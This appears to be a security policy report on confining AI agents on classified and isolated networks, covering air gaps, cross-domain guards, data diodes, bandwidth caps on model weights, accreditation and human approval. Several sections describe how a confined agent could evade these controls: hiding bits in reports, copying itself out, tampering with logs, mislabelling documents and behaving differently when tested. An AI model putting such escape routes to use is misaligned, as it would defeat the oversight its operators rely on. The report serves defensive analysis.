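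**Deployed agents** lose almost nothing they need when they run behind an air gap. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommend running AI models on isolated networks in national defence and critical infrastructure, so that users' data never reaches an outside provider. This is a good reason to use an air gap, but it puts the model on the protected side with the secrets. The gap keeps outsiders from directing the agent over a live connection and keeps the agent from sending those secrets out over one. It does not restrict what the agent does to other machines on the same network.

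Under this arrangement, staff must also carry in each new version of the model and the documents it will work on. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading the billions of numbers that make it up. Viggh and Tsagaratos list prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a model in the material it reads, among the dangers of cloud-based AI. Isolation removes the live connection, but somebody still has to vet the documents for hidden instructions.

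Air gaps constrain confined agents most, because an agent acting alone has no network route to copy itself elsewhere. A test environment that relies on logical separation cannot guarantee that no such route exists.

But the people who confine an agent generally want something from it, such as test results, an analysis or a piece of code, and they have to take that output across the gap. The US government's definition requires them to review it properly, but they may merely carry it. If they run the agent's code on a connected computer without understanding it, they have themselves taken the agent's work out of the isolated network.

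## Cross-domain guards and one-way links

A cross-domain guard replaces the person carrying a drive with a machine that stays connected to both networks. Guards are good at checking a file's form and labels but much worse at checking what its text means, which matters a lot when an AI agent writes or reads it.

### The Bell–LaPadula model

In the early 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, researchers at the MITRE Corporation, worked out for the US Air Force how one computer could hold secrets at several levels. Their model has subjects, which are users and the programs running for them, and objects, such as files. Each has a level, and two rules connect them:

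A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if level(*s*) ≥ level(*o*).

A subject *s* may write to an object *o* only if level(*s*) ≤ level(*o*).

A program running at Secret may therefore read a Confidential file but not write to it, and add to a Top Secret file but not read it. In the full model, a level also includes categories, so a program needs a high enough clearance and every category on the file to read it.

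The write rule looks odd, since people with clearances send unclassified emails all day. Its purpose is to deal with programs. A trustworthy person may run a program that quietly copies whatever it reads into a less protected file, and the write rule prevents this without anyone having to judge the program. If a program reads object *a* and writes to object *b*, then

level(*a*) ≤ level(*s*) ≤ level(*b*),

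so information can stay at its level or move up, but never down. The same holds for any chain of programs passing information along. As long as the levels stay fixed and the computer enforces both rules correctly, a thousand cooperating copies of an agent could not bring a secret down any better than one could.

The model protects only secrecy, which leaves a large gap. A program at a low level may write to higher levels, so harmful data can move up freely. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, later proposed the reverse, a model in which data may only move down. A system that strictly applied both models with the same levels would allow no data to move between levels.

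Organisations also need to break the write rule. For example, a headquarters on a Secret network may have to send an unclassified warning to a partner without access to Secret systems. The model exempts trusted subjects from the rule, including a guard that releases data to a lower network. The guard is meant to ensure that nothing else gets the same exemption.

Governments mostly keep classification levels on separate networks rather than on one machine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns that a single machine holding every level has to keep every label correct for the life of the information. When the centre updated its guidance in 2021, Australia had no authorised system of that kind.

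### One document's route through a guard

Suppose an analyst on a Secret network wants to send a two-page unclassified report to a partner on an ordinary government network. Products differ, but the Australian guidance describes roughly these steps.

1. **The guard breaks the connection.** It checks the account that sent the file, which may belong to a person or a program, and ends the network connection there. It forwards none of the original traffic. Later it opens a new connection on the other side, often with a different protocol, so an attack on the networking software itself should go no further.
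2. **It rebuilds the file.** The guard takes the report apart, discards anything that the file type does not allow, and writes a clean copy in a simple format. It does the same to any files embedded in the report.
3. **It checks labels and content.** The guard compares the new file with a schema, a description of what a valid file contains. It confirms that the label permits the destination and searches for forbidden words.
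4. **A person may review it.** The reviewer should know the subject, and the system should show them any hidden content.
5. **The guard releases or refuses the file.** Refusal is the default, including when one of the guard's own components fails, and the guard records the decision.

Files going the other way pass through different filters, which mainly check for malware rather than leaks. In both directions, the guard also checks for unusual traffic volumes and transfers at unexpected times.

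*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), compares a cross-domain guard with a firewall. A firewall normally sits between networks at the same security level and blocks some of the traffic between them. A guard opens a few narrow routes between two networks that are otherwise separate.

The most widely deployed cross-domain products let someone at a computer on a higher-security network operate a desktop on a lower-security one. They send keystrokes and mouse movements down and a picture of the screen up, but do not transfer files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that users may type secrets into the wrong window, by accident or on purpose. An AI agent that works through a screen and keyboard could do the same, and a guard would have no file to rebuild.

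### What one-way hardware guarantees

A data diode usually consists of a light source on the sending side, an optical fibre, and a light detector on the receiving side. Because the receiving side has no light source on that link, no data can travel back over it, whatever the software at either end does.

A data diode makes ordinary networking awkward because the receiving computer normally confirms what has arrived, and the diode blocks those confirmations. Software on the sending side has to supply them instead and send the data across in a simpler form. Software on the receiving side then starts a new connection. The sender cannot tell whether any data was lost, so it may have to send everything more than once.

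A software filter blocks return traffic only while its code is correct and its settings are unchanged. An agent that took over the filter might reopen the path. Taking over the computers on both sides of a diode would not let the agent send traffic back through it, because the diode lacks the hardware for a return path. A diode that only lets data into a secret network therefore enforces Bell and LaPadula's write rule in hardware.

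| Link | What the hardware guarantees | What still depends on filters or people |
|---|---|---|
| Diode pointing in | Nothing leaves over this link | Whether harmful content enters |
| Diode pointing out | Nothing enters over this link | Whether secrets leave |
| One diode in each direction | Each flow stays on its own path | Whether harmful content enters and whether secrets leave |

In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) argue formally for the simplest arrangement, a terminal that runs its own AI model and can only receive data. They argue that the terminal faces fewer threats because it has no return path to any outside network. This seems right under their definition of the adversary, though they have an interest in the design, and a provisional patent application covers parts of it. Someone using the terminal could still carry information out.

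Most networks need traffic in both directions, and a common solution is a pair of diodes with filters around them. The diodes force each flow through the right filters, but together they form a loop. One of the main threats listed in the Australian guidance is an attacker who sends malicious software up so that it can leak data down the return path. An agent that could use the loop would also regain the feedback that an air gap blocks, and only the filters could prevent this.

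### What a guard must demonstrate

Raise the Bar, the US programme for guards, began with an admission that older guards were inadequate. The US Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) calls past systems "deficient from a development, deployment and use perspective" and dates the revised strategy to November 2017. According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the programme is meant to apply to every guard that protects US classified information or is sold for export.

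According to Adam, a laboratory tests every feature of a new guard, even those the customer does not plan to use, and tests later changes separately. Testers also examine the guard where it will operate. On the Defense Department's classified networks, a guard must be on an approved list, and officials renew its approval every year. A new design takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

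The NSA updates the requirements annually to cover new threats and newly found vulnerabilities, a pace set with human attackers in mind. Operators must also install patches throughout a guard's life. If AI systems can find flaws in a guard's software within days, yearly updates may be too slow, and much would depend on how quickly operators can patch the guard, which must be retested after every change.

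Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published 13 principles for cross domain security. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*, each describes a protection against one type of attack, and assessors should measure a guard against all of them for its particular use. *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from the manufacturer Everfox, lists the principles, which include protection against hostile content, unauthorised export and persistent compromise, where an attacker keeps a foothold in the guard itself.

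The UK NCSC changed its approach to cross-domain security in May 2026. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says that cross-domain security is "not just a single appliance" between two networks, and it assumes attackers can find or obtain unknown flaws and chain them together. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the new model as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves. It also reports that the NCSC links the change partly to the use of AI to find weaknesses.

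Under the Australian guidance, an organisation should show that its guard has suitable filters, that data cannot bypass them, and that the failure of one component will not expose the high side. According to the guidance, this is hard to prove, and confidence falls as the permitted data becomes more complex. The directorate does not expect whole guards to go through its most demanding evaluation. It recommends using individual components that have gone through that evaluation, such as data diodes, and suggests that organisations first consider whether they need another guard.

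### Why text is harder to check than files

Rebuilding a file protects against ordinary malware because that malware depends on the file's exact bytes. A malicious document might exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, and a clean copy with the same words but different bytes is harmless. A language model, however, acts on the words, which rebuilding is designed to preserve, so an instruction to the model hidden in a paragraph will survive.

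The schema check is similarly weak when it has to handle free text. A guard can reject a position report whose latitude is not between −90 and 90 degrees, but no such range exists for a paragraph of English. A filter that looks for a secret project's name will miss a description that avoids the name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says word filters alone will not stop someone deliberately smuggling data out. It adds that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, so a guard handling complex files can only reduce the rate at which hidden data escapes. Even at one hidden bit per document, 256 documents would carry a 256-bit key, and an agent that writes reports all day might produce that many in a day.

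Labels help only if they are correct. A guard can confirm that a report marked "unclassified" may go to an unclassified network, but this check establishes very little if the agent that wrote the report, or another program, chose the marking. A human reviewer can consider what the report means, though the Australian guidance warns that people cannot reliably spot hidden content without technical help.

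In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues address the inward half of this problem by treating text, images, code or any other data designed to mislead an AI model as something a boundary should block, just as it blocks malicious software. They require all outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening. But they describe reliable detection of misleading content as an open research problem, and say the best available defences are not enough against sophisticated adversaries. They still require the screening, along with investment in better detection.

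Under the detailed rules, a person sees only the material that the detector has flagged or could not process, so a text that fools the detector may pass without anyone reading it. Making the detector more sensitive would also produce more false alarms. Suppose 10,000 documents arrive each day and one is hostile. A detector that catches 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. The draft allows an organisation to review only a sample of what its detector quarantines, which suggests that Thiergart and colleagues expect the volume to be a problem.

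An outside agent should therefore find it hard to get a working program through a good guard, but much easier to get text through. Until recently this weakness was tolerable, because text could do little unless a person believed it. If the secret network now has an AI system that reads incoming documents and can take actions, text may be able to cause harm without any person believing it.

The most dependable approach is to let less data through. The Australian guidance recommends limiting the types of data a guard accepts, and an organisation could apply this strictly to AI systems. If an agent may send only one of ten agreed codes, each message carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, excluding any information conveyed by its timing. Such an agent could sort alerts but could not write the reports most organisations want.

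### Two designs for AI data centres

AI companies also have secrets, above all their models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Two designs published in 2026 borrow ideas from guards and diodes to protect those weights.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, from March 2026, is designed to defend against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues propose an air-gapped network for developing, training and using models inside a company. The network may cover several sites joined by encrypted links. Its "Weight Enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only tested and signed code, and each enclave must fit inside one facility. AI models run research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves.

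Hardware on the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. The cap is meant to work even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. Data too large to send under the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across distant sites. The cap relies on an assumption, stated in the draft, that the models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If they are not, the company needs another control.

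The draft suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. That might also remove evidence an outside monitor could have used, so the monitor would probably have to run inside. The draft also suggests sending out only high-level experiment plans, which less capable models would carry out. A plan written by one AI system for another is short enough to fit under any practical bandwidth cap, and a guard cannot judge that kind of text with fixed rules.

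*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published by the US research organisation RAND in August 2026, has a narrower scope, covering data centres that would run already trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols, meaning that engineers prove mathematically that the rules for exchanging messages meet a specification. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of software error at the boundary, but it can show that a correctly formed answer is harmless only if someone can first define "harmless" in the specification.

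RAND says the design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says organisations could build them today with proven technologies, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim is still untested in a working centre.

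In their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, make much the same choices: intermittent service, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and few people on site. They conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside" and that designers should start by removing every feature the job does not need.

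| | SL5 draft | RAND design |
|---|---|---|
| Work it supports | Training, research and internal use of models | Running trained models |
| Main limit on what leaves | Physical cap on outbound bandwidth | Diodes and formally verified protocols |
| Main operational cost | Large transfers need physical media | Limited connectivity and fixed software |

RAND's version looks easier to defend, because a fixed system with one job has fewer flows to check. But it is less useful to the companies whose models would be most dangerous if stolen, since they change their software constantly. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, says current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5. It expects that, on the present path, these companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

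### What a bandwidth cap protects

The time a file takes to leave is its size divided by the rate of the link. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at one megabit per second it needs

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

A 256-bit cryptographic key needs

256 ÷ 10⁶ = 0.000256 seconds, or about a quarter of a millisecond.

| What leaves | Size | Time at one megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
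| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days |
| A collection of source code | 10 megabytes | 80 seconds |
| A page of text | 3,000 bytes | 0.024 seconds |
| A cryptographic key | 256 bits | 0.00026 seconds |

Slowing the link is not a practical way to protect the key. For a 256-bit key to take 93 days to leak, the link would have to be capped at one bit every 8.7 hours, which is too slow to send out any useful data.

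The cap on outbound data is one of the strongest controls available against an agent trying to copy its own weights out of the network. It works even if nobody recognises the theft, and a thousand copies of the agent would have to share the same link. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that nobody can memorise a terabyte-scale file or read it aloud, so even a willing human helper would need to carry the weights out on hardware.

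The 93 days are useful only if defenders detect the leak within that time. Defenders should also calculate the cap from the smallest version of the model worth stealing. If a version a quarter of the size would still be valuable, stealing it would take 23 days, which is too short for a company that needs a month to detect a leak.

Short secrets need protection that does not depend on a slow link, because an idea that took a year to find may fit on one page, and a one-megabit link can carry about 40 pages a second. A hardware security module protects keys by not releasing them, however fast the link is. Research ideas cannot be kept in such a module, because people and AI systems have to read them to do their work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a separate RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, covers this problem.

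### Why silence about failures is weak evidence

There are very few public accounts of guards failing. The US Army memo's remark about past deficiencies is a rare official admission, but it does not specify what went wrong or whether anything got through.

A Gmail user exposed DigiNotar's failure, but outsiders usually cannot see either network that a guard connects, and the owners have good reasons to keep a breach secret. Adam calls guards a "high value target", and the detailed US requirements are on a restricted government site. Bachicha (2022) notes in *Birds of a Feather*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation, that the NSA's cross-domain office researches threats to guards and circulates its findings. Officials therefore presumably know more than the public about attacks on guards.

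A rough calculation shows how little the silence is worth. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that some guard has failed seriously and that none has. Let *h* be the chance that such a failure would stay hidden. After hearing of none, the probability that none has happened is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*h*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *h*).

If 95% of failures would stay hidden, the probability rises only from 50% to 51%, but if 10% would, it rises to 91%. For classified networks, 95% seems much closer to the truth.

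The lack of reports is not evidence that guards fail, either. Spies may have had little need to attack guards while staff were carrying USB drives between networks. An AI agent acting alone cannot carry a drive, so where a network has a guard, it may be the agent's only way across. Agents could therefore attack guards much more persistently than people ever did.

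## Accreditation of systems and of AI products

A cross-domain guard may run on the US military's classified networks only while it has current approval from an official. Nearly every other federal computer system needs a similar approval, called an authorization to operate. An agent acting alone cannot obtain one, because only a senior official can grant it. But an authorization is a document, so it stops an agent only where something on the network enforces it.

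### How a system gets its authorization

The US process follows NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has six steps after some preparation. A military unit would go through this process if it wanted, for example, an AI assistant that searches aircraft maintenance records.

1. **Categorise.** The system's owner rates how much harm would follow if the records leaked, if someone altered them, or if they became unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high. For an ordinary federal system the highest of the three sets the overall level, while national security systems keep the ratings separate.
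2. **Select.** The owner starts from a standard set of controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue, and adjusts it to fit. The set for a low-impact system has 149 entries, and the set for a high-impact one has 370.
3. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place and describe them in a security plan.
4. **Assess.** Assessors read the plan, interview staff and test the controls. The owner then writes a schedule for fixing whatever failed.
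5. **Authorise.** A named official reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official may delegate most of the work, but not the decision or the signature.
6. **Monitor.** Staff track changes and new weaknesses, and a significant change can send the system back for another decision.

An authorised system may therefore have faults that everyone involved knows about. The official has accepted them, usually on the promise of a fix.

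### What the baseline denies an agent

Accreditation covers a specific baseline configuration of approved software, connections and account privileges. Anyone who wants to add to it has to request a change. An agent has no authority to approve its own request, so it cannot lawfully install a program, open a link to another network or give itself new privileges on its own.

The word "lawfully" matters because rules restrain employees partly through the threat of losing their jobs, clearances or liberty, and an agent has none of these to lose. Its training may incline it to follow rules, but if it does not, only the technical controls behind the baseline can constrain it.

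| Rule in the authorization | What enforces it | What happens without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved software | Computers refuse any program that is not on a list | The agent can run new programs until somebody notices |
| Use only approved connections | Network equipment rejects unknown devices and routes | The agent can use any path that happens to exist |
| Hold only approved privileges | A separate system, which the agent cannot administer, grants them | The agent can keep any privilege it acquires |

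Agents complicate the first rule because many of them routinely write programs. An official could treat each program as new software, which would make a coding agent almost useless, or approve in advance anything the agent runs inside an enclosure. Most organisations will probably choose the second option, so their protection will come from the enclosure rather than from the official's judgement of each program.

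Enforcement also does nothing about a bad item that is already on the list, as SolarWinds' Orion was at several federal agencies.

### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's staff records, and in 2014 it also held the files from background investigations for security clearances. In November of that year, its Inspector General reported that 21 of the agency's 47 major systems had been due for authorization during the year. OPM had not finished authorizing 11 of them, which were running without a valid authorization. Two of the 11 belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. The Inspector General recommended that OPM consider shutting down the unauthorized systems, but OPM kept them running.

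In June 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen personnel records. It later reported that background-investigation data on 21.5 million people had been stolen.

The dates don't clearly show that the missing authorizations caused the breach. The intruders took the background files in the summer of 2014, before the audit came out. They also got in with a contractor's credentials, which renewed paperwork would not have cancelled. The audit's more useful warning was that none of the 47 systems required staff to log in with their government smartcards. A proper authorization would have forced an official either to fix that or to accept the risk in writing.

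The OPM case shows that little happens when an authorization lapses. No machine shut down automatically, and OPM's leaders had strong reasons not to switch off systems that people relied on. The expiration would have made no immediate difference to an agent on one of those systems.

### Weapon systems

In October 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, reviewed weapon programmes that, unlike OPM's systems, generally had plenty of paperwork. It found that military security testers had routinely discovered serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined from 2012 to 2017. In one test, two people gained initial access within an hour and full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

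One programme had installed a control that limited each user to the privileges of their role, but had left the system's internal traffic unencrypted, which exposed an administrator's password to ordinary users. An assessor using a checklist could still have correctly marked the role-based control as present.

Programme officials told the GAO that they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic. According to one test report, a programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

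These systems were still in development, so the review does not measure how secure authorised weapons are. It is better evidence about the assessment step, where people who inspected the controls reached very different conclusions from those who attacked them. The attackers mostly used simple tools, so a moderately skilled AI agent could probably have matched them.

A GAO follow-up in 2021 found that three of the five weapons contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the military awarded them. More recently, *Weapon System Vulnerabilities Introduced by Cloud Environments and Cyber Survivability*, a research topic on the website of the US Air Force's Air University, calls the authorization of risk for weapons that depend on the cloud "disjointed".

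### Cloud One

On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud computing platform (carried by The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). According to the report, staff discovered the intrusion during an upgrade in the month or so before the story. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had stolen anything.

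Public accounts of the breach's severity differ. An anonymous source quoted by the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system but critical parts* (2026), dated the breach to early 2026 and called it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical system. If that date and Reuters' are both right, the intruders went unnoticed for more than half a year, which casts some doubt on the source's description of the breach as minor.

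*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) cites one source who says the hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of the platform that manages everything else. The Pentagon has not confirmed this.

Cloud One uses a zero trust design, in which the system checks every request, including those from inside the network. In a 2023 commentary for the news site FedScoop, its leaders claimed a "100% success rate" against attempts to penetrate it. John Kindervag, who devised zero trust, told Bernstein that when such a system fails, there has been "a policy failure in some part of the process", though he was not speaking about Cloud One specifically. His explanation may be true, but it would excuse the design after any breach, so it does little to help an official decide whether to trust such a system.

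Shared platforms make this problem bigger. The owner of an application on a cloud platform normally inherits many of the platform's controls without having to assess them again. This saves a great deal of work but creates a shared point of failure, because dozens of authorizations can depend on one control plane.

None of the three cases involved an AI agent, as far as anyone has reported. But in each case, the intruders or testers worked over a network and exploited differences between what was documented and what the machines did, which an agent can do without human help.

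### Making authorization faster

Officials have complained for years that the accreditation process is slow and adds more paperwork than security. The Pentagon has itself criticised the process for depending on static checklists and manual work, and in September 2025 it announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The new process has five phases, from design to operations, and relies heavily on automation and constant monitoring.

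The new scheme builds on continuous authorization, which the Pentagon set out in 2022. The official approves the team that produces a system and the methods it uses, instead of approving one version of the system for a fixed period, often three years. The team may then release new versions without seeking approval again, as long as it monitors its controls, actively defends the system and secures its software supply chain.

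Civilian agencies are moving the same way. In March 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that authorises commercial cloud services for federal use, announced an authorisation route called 20x. FedRAMP aims to have software validate more than 80% of the route's requirements, replacing written descriptions of how each control works.

The case for speed is good because a team that releases software weekly will change it about 156 times in three years, so the system will soon no longer be the one the official approved. Delay also leaves known flaws open. After the discovery at Cloud One, according to Reuters' sources, staff could not update existing applications, even as companies across the technology industry were disclosing serious vulnerabilities. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft known as SP 800-239, reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its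 first known use in an attack has shrunk greatly since 2018. An authorization process that delays a fix for months may do more harm than the fix could.

They also think that traditional audits suit AI poorly, because an audit captures a single moment while models and data change constantly. They therefore recommend automatic logging wherever data moves.

Critics of faster authorization can point to the GAO's finding that a control in one weapon system failed even though it was switched on. Software is good at checking whether a control is switched on, so an automated process could approve the same mistake in minutes.

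A second objection applies particularly to agents. Continuous authorization relies on evidence the system produces about itself, and an agent in control of that system might be able to alter the evidence, as DigiNotar's intruder did with logs. Collecting it out-of-band would make tampering much harder, but this costs more than a dashboard and is easy to leave out when the aim is speed.

The arguments can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of change. Fast approval makes sense for a security patch, which usually leaves the system's powers unchanged, but much less sense for a new connection or privilege. Guo and Tomlinson propose a similar approach for AI data centres, with automated monitoring throughout and a mechanism that requires a person's final approval for critical actions such as putting a new model into service.

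Despite its broader title, their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, supply chain and personnel to other work. It does not bind national security systems, and it concludes that established standards for AI data centre security do not yet exist. It also warns about out-of-band channels. Servers in these centres have built-in controllers that let administrators restart and reconfigure the servers over a separate management network. Because the controllers work independently of the server's operating system, an intruder on that network could bypass many of the defences that an assessor would normally check.

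### How AI products got onto military networks

The US military sorts cloud services by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold.

| Impact Level | What the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some from national security systems |
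| 6 | Information classified up to Secret |
| 7 | The most highly classified information |

The military no longer uses Levels 1 and 3. Level 7 is a "semi-official term", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026).

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements to put AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

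An agreement with a company is not an authorization for a system. Breaking Defense describes the companies' AI as approved for these networks, but also reports that some firms were still finalising contracts and that the Pentagon had not said when the models would be available. The official release refers only to agreements to deploy, and does not mention test results or conditions on what the models may do.

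Both security and politics affected the list. Anthropic was missing, although its Claude model was already running on classified networks as part of a system from the defence company Palantir. The administration had tried to ban Anthropic from government work, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on a single partner was irresponsible. Having several suppliers is a reasonable aim, but it does little to show whether any one product is safe on a classified network.

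More is public about the timetable for unclassified work. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to the military's GenAI.mil platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, OpenAI said it would launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It launched on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and after what Tucker (2026) reports were months of security testing (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). xAI's Grok joined the platform at the same time (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

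The delay is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the approval process has some effect. The launch slipped even though the Pentagon wanted the product and its supplier had announced it, though testing may not have caused the whole delay. The classified agreements are harder to reconcile with this view, because OpenAI signed them four months before the military approved ChatGPT for unclassified use.

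### An AI system that classifies information

In October 2026 the Pentagon went further and started to bring AI into one of the decisions on which the other controls depend. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a memo in which Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a small trial within six months. The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed.

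If the trial succeeds, the system is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which are the first decisions that a piece of information is secret. Specially designated officials have made those decisions until now. Feinberg's phrase could mean a reliable record of what officials decided, which would be useful and fairly harmless, or a system that in practice makes the decisions under an official's name.

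The need for help is real. The Air Force described a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper, along with high error rates and frequent over-classification. At one minute a page, reading the backlog would take

140,000,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 2.3 million hours,

or more than 1,100 people working for a year. But the same figure limits how well anyone could check the AI's work. If it mislabelled one page in 1,000, there would be 140,000 errors, and a reviewer who sampled 1% of the pages would expect to see about 1,400 of them.

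Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling, and that most information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that errors might happen faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from several harmless-looking releases.

The most serious error would be a label that is too low, since guards depend on correct labels. An agent might cause such an error just through the wording of the documents it writes. The pilot does not show that this will happen, and officials could prevent some of these errors by requiring a person's approval before any AI system lowers a classification.

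### Does anyone assess how the agent behaves?

A person who wants to work on a secret network goes through a background investigation, and the computer they will use goes through accreditation. An AI agent goes through only accreditation, although its work may resemble the person's more than the computer's. Guo and Tomlinson write that agents' autonomy makes them "insiders", but their document does not cover personnel.

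Most of the controls in SP 800-53 concern a program's surroundings, such as who can reach it, what it can connect to, and what the system records. These controls are worth assessing, and they limit the harm a badly behaved agent can do, but they don't show whether an agent is badly behaved. If an assessor installed two models in turn on the same servers, one dependable and one that tends to hide its mistakes, most of the results would be identical. An Impact Level has the same limitation, since it rates the environment in which a model runs.

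NIST has begun to address this. In August 2025 it proposed versions of its catalogue adapted to AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The SL5 draft adapts the same catalogue for AI companies. "Security testing" of a product like ChatGPT can also include tests of the model itself. The Pentagon does not appear to have published what its testers tried or found.

Testing behaviour well enough would be difficult in any case. If an agent completes *n* independent tests without a serious failure, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about

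3 ÷ *n*.

An agent that completes 3,000 tests without a serious failure could still fail seriously in as many as one in 1,000 tasks. The War Department counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil within five months. If 200,000 agents each did one task a day at that rate, there would be 200 serious failures daily. The true number might be zero, but the tests could not establish that. The tests are also weaker evidence if the agent can tell them from real work and behaves differently.

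An official also could not examine each agent separately, because 200,000 new agents in five months is more than 1,300 a day. The official has to authorise the platform and set limits on what any agent built there may do. Those limits need technical enforcement more than any other part of the authorisation.

An official can at least write the exact version of the model into the baseline, so that a new version requires a new decision. Otherwise a supplier could change how every agent on the network behaves through a routine update. This precaution is burdensome because AI companies release new models every few months. If each version took as long to reach the military as ChatGPT did, the military would often start using a model that its maker had already replaced.

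## Human approval and where it fails

An authorising official decides once, before a system starts work, whether it may operate. After that, other people make smaller decisions every day. They approve its requests, release its files, carry in its updates and check the identity of anyone asking for a new password. Most of the published evidence suggests people do these jobs badly when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless.

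### Five jobs at a checkpoint

| Job | What it relies on | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a request | The approver understands what the action will do | The approver says yes out of habit |
| Reviewing data for release | The reviewer can recognise a secret, even a reworded one | The secret looks like ordinary text |
| Carrying media | The carrier knows where a drive has been | The carrier brings in an infected drive |
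| Proving identity | Only the right person has, knows or can show something | Staff accept an impostor |
| Holding a clearance | Past conduct predicts future conduct | A trusted person takes secrets out |

Someone can do one of these jobs well without making the others safer. A cleared courier may deliver a drive on time to the right person without knowing it is infected. A clearance is also a status rather than a task. Investigators look into a person's past, and everyone who later works with that person relies on the investigators' conclusions.

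Researchers have run good experiments on how people approve requests, plug in drives and fall for fake emails. The subjects were browser users, students, hospital staff and volunteers, so their failure rates may not apply to a key custodian in a guarded room. The reasons they failed are more likely to apply.

### Browser warnings

When a browser cannot verify a website's certificate, it usually warns the user and lets them decide whether to continue. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues tested these warnings in a laboratory on 100 people who were looking up information. On a bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued past the warning, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3.

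*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings on their own computers, using data they had agreed to share.

| Warning | Continued past it in Firefox | Continued past it in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded five of the six warnings. Laboratory studies had probably overstated how often people ignore warnings. When another team repeated Sunshine's experiment, 46% of its subjects said they had continued past the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

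Users ignored Chrome's certificate warning much more often than the other warnings, and it is the one that most resembles a routine approval at work. Warnings about malicious software and phishing are nearly always right, but legitimate websites with bad settings trigger many certificate warnings. Chrome also repeated its warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted a site. Among Chrome's certificate errors, users ignored the most common one most often, 81.8% of the time, and about half of those users did so in less than two seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue.

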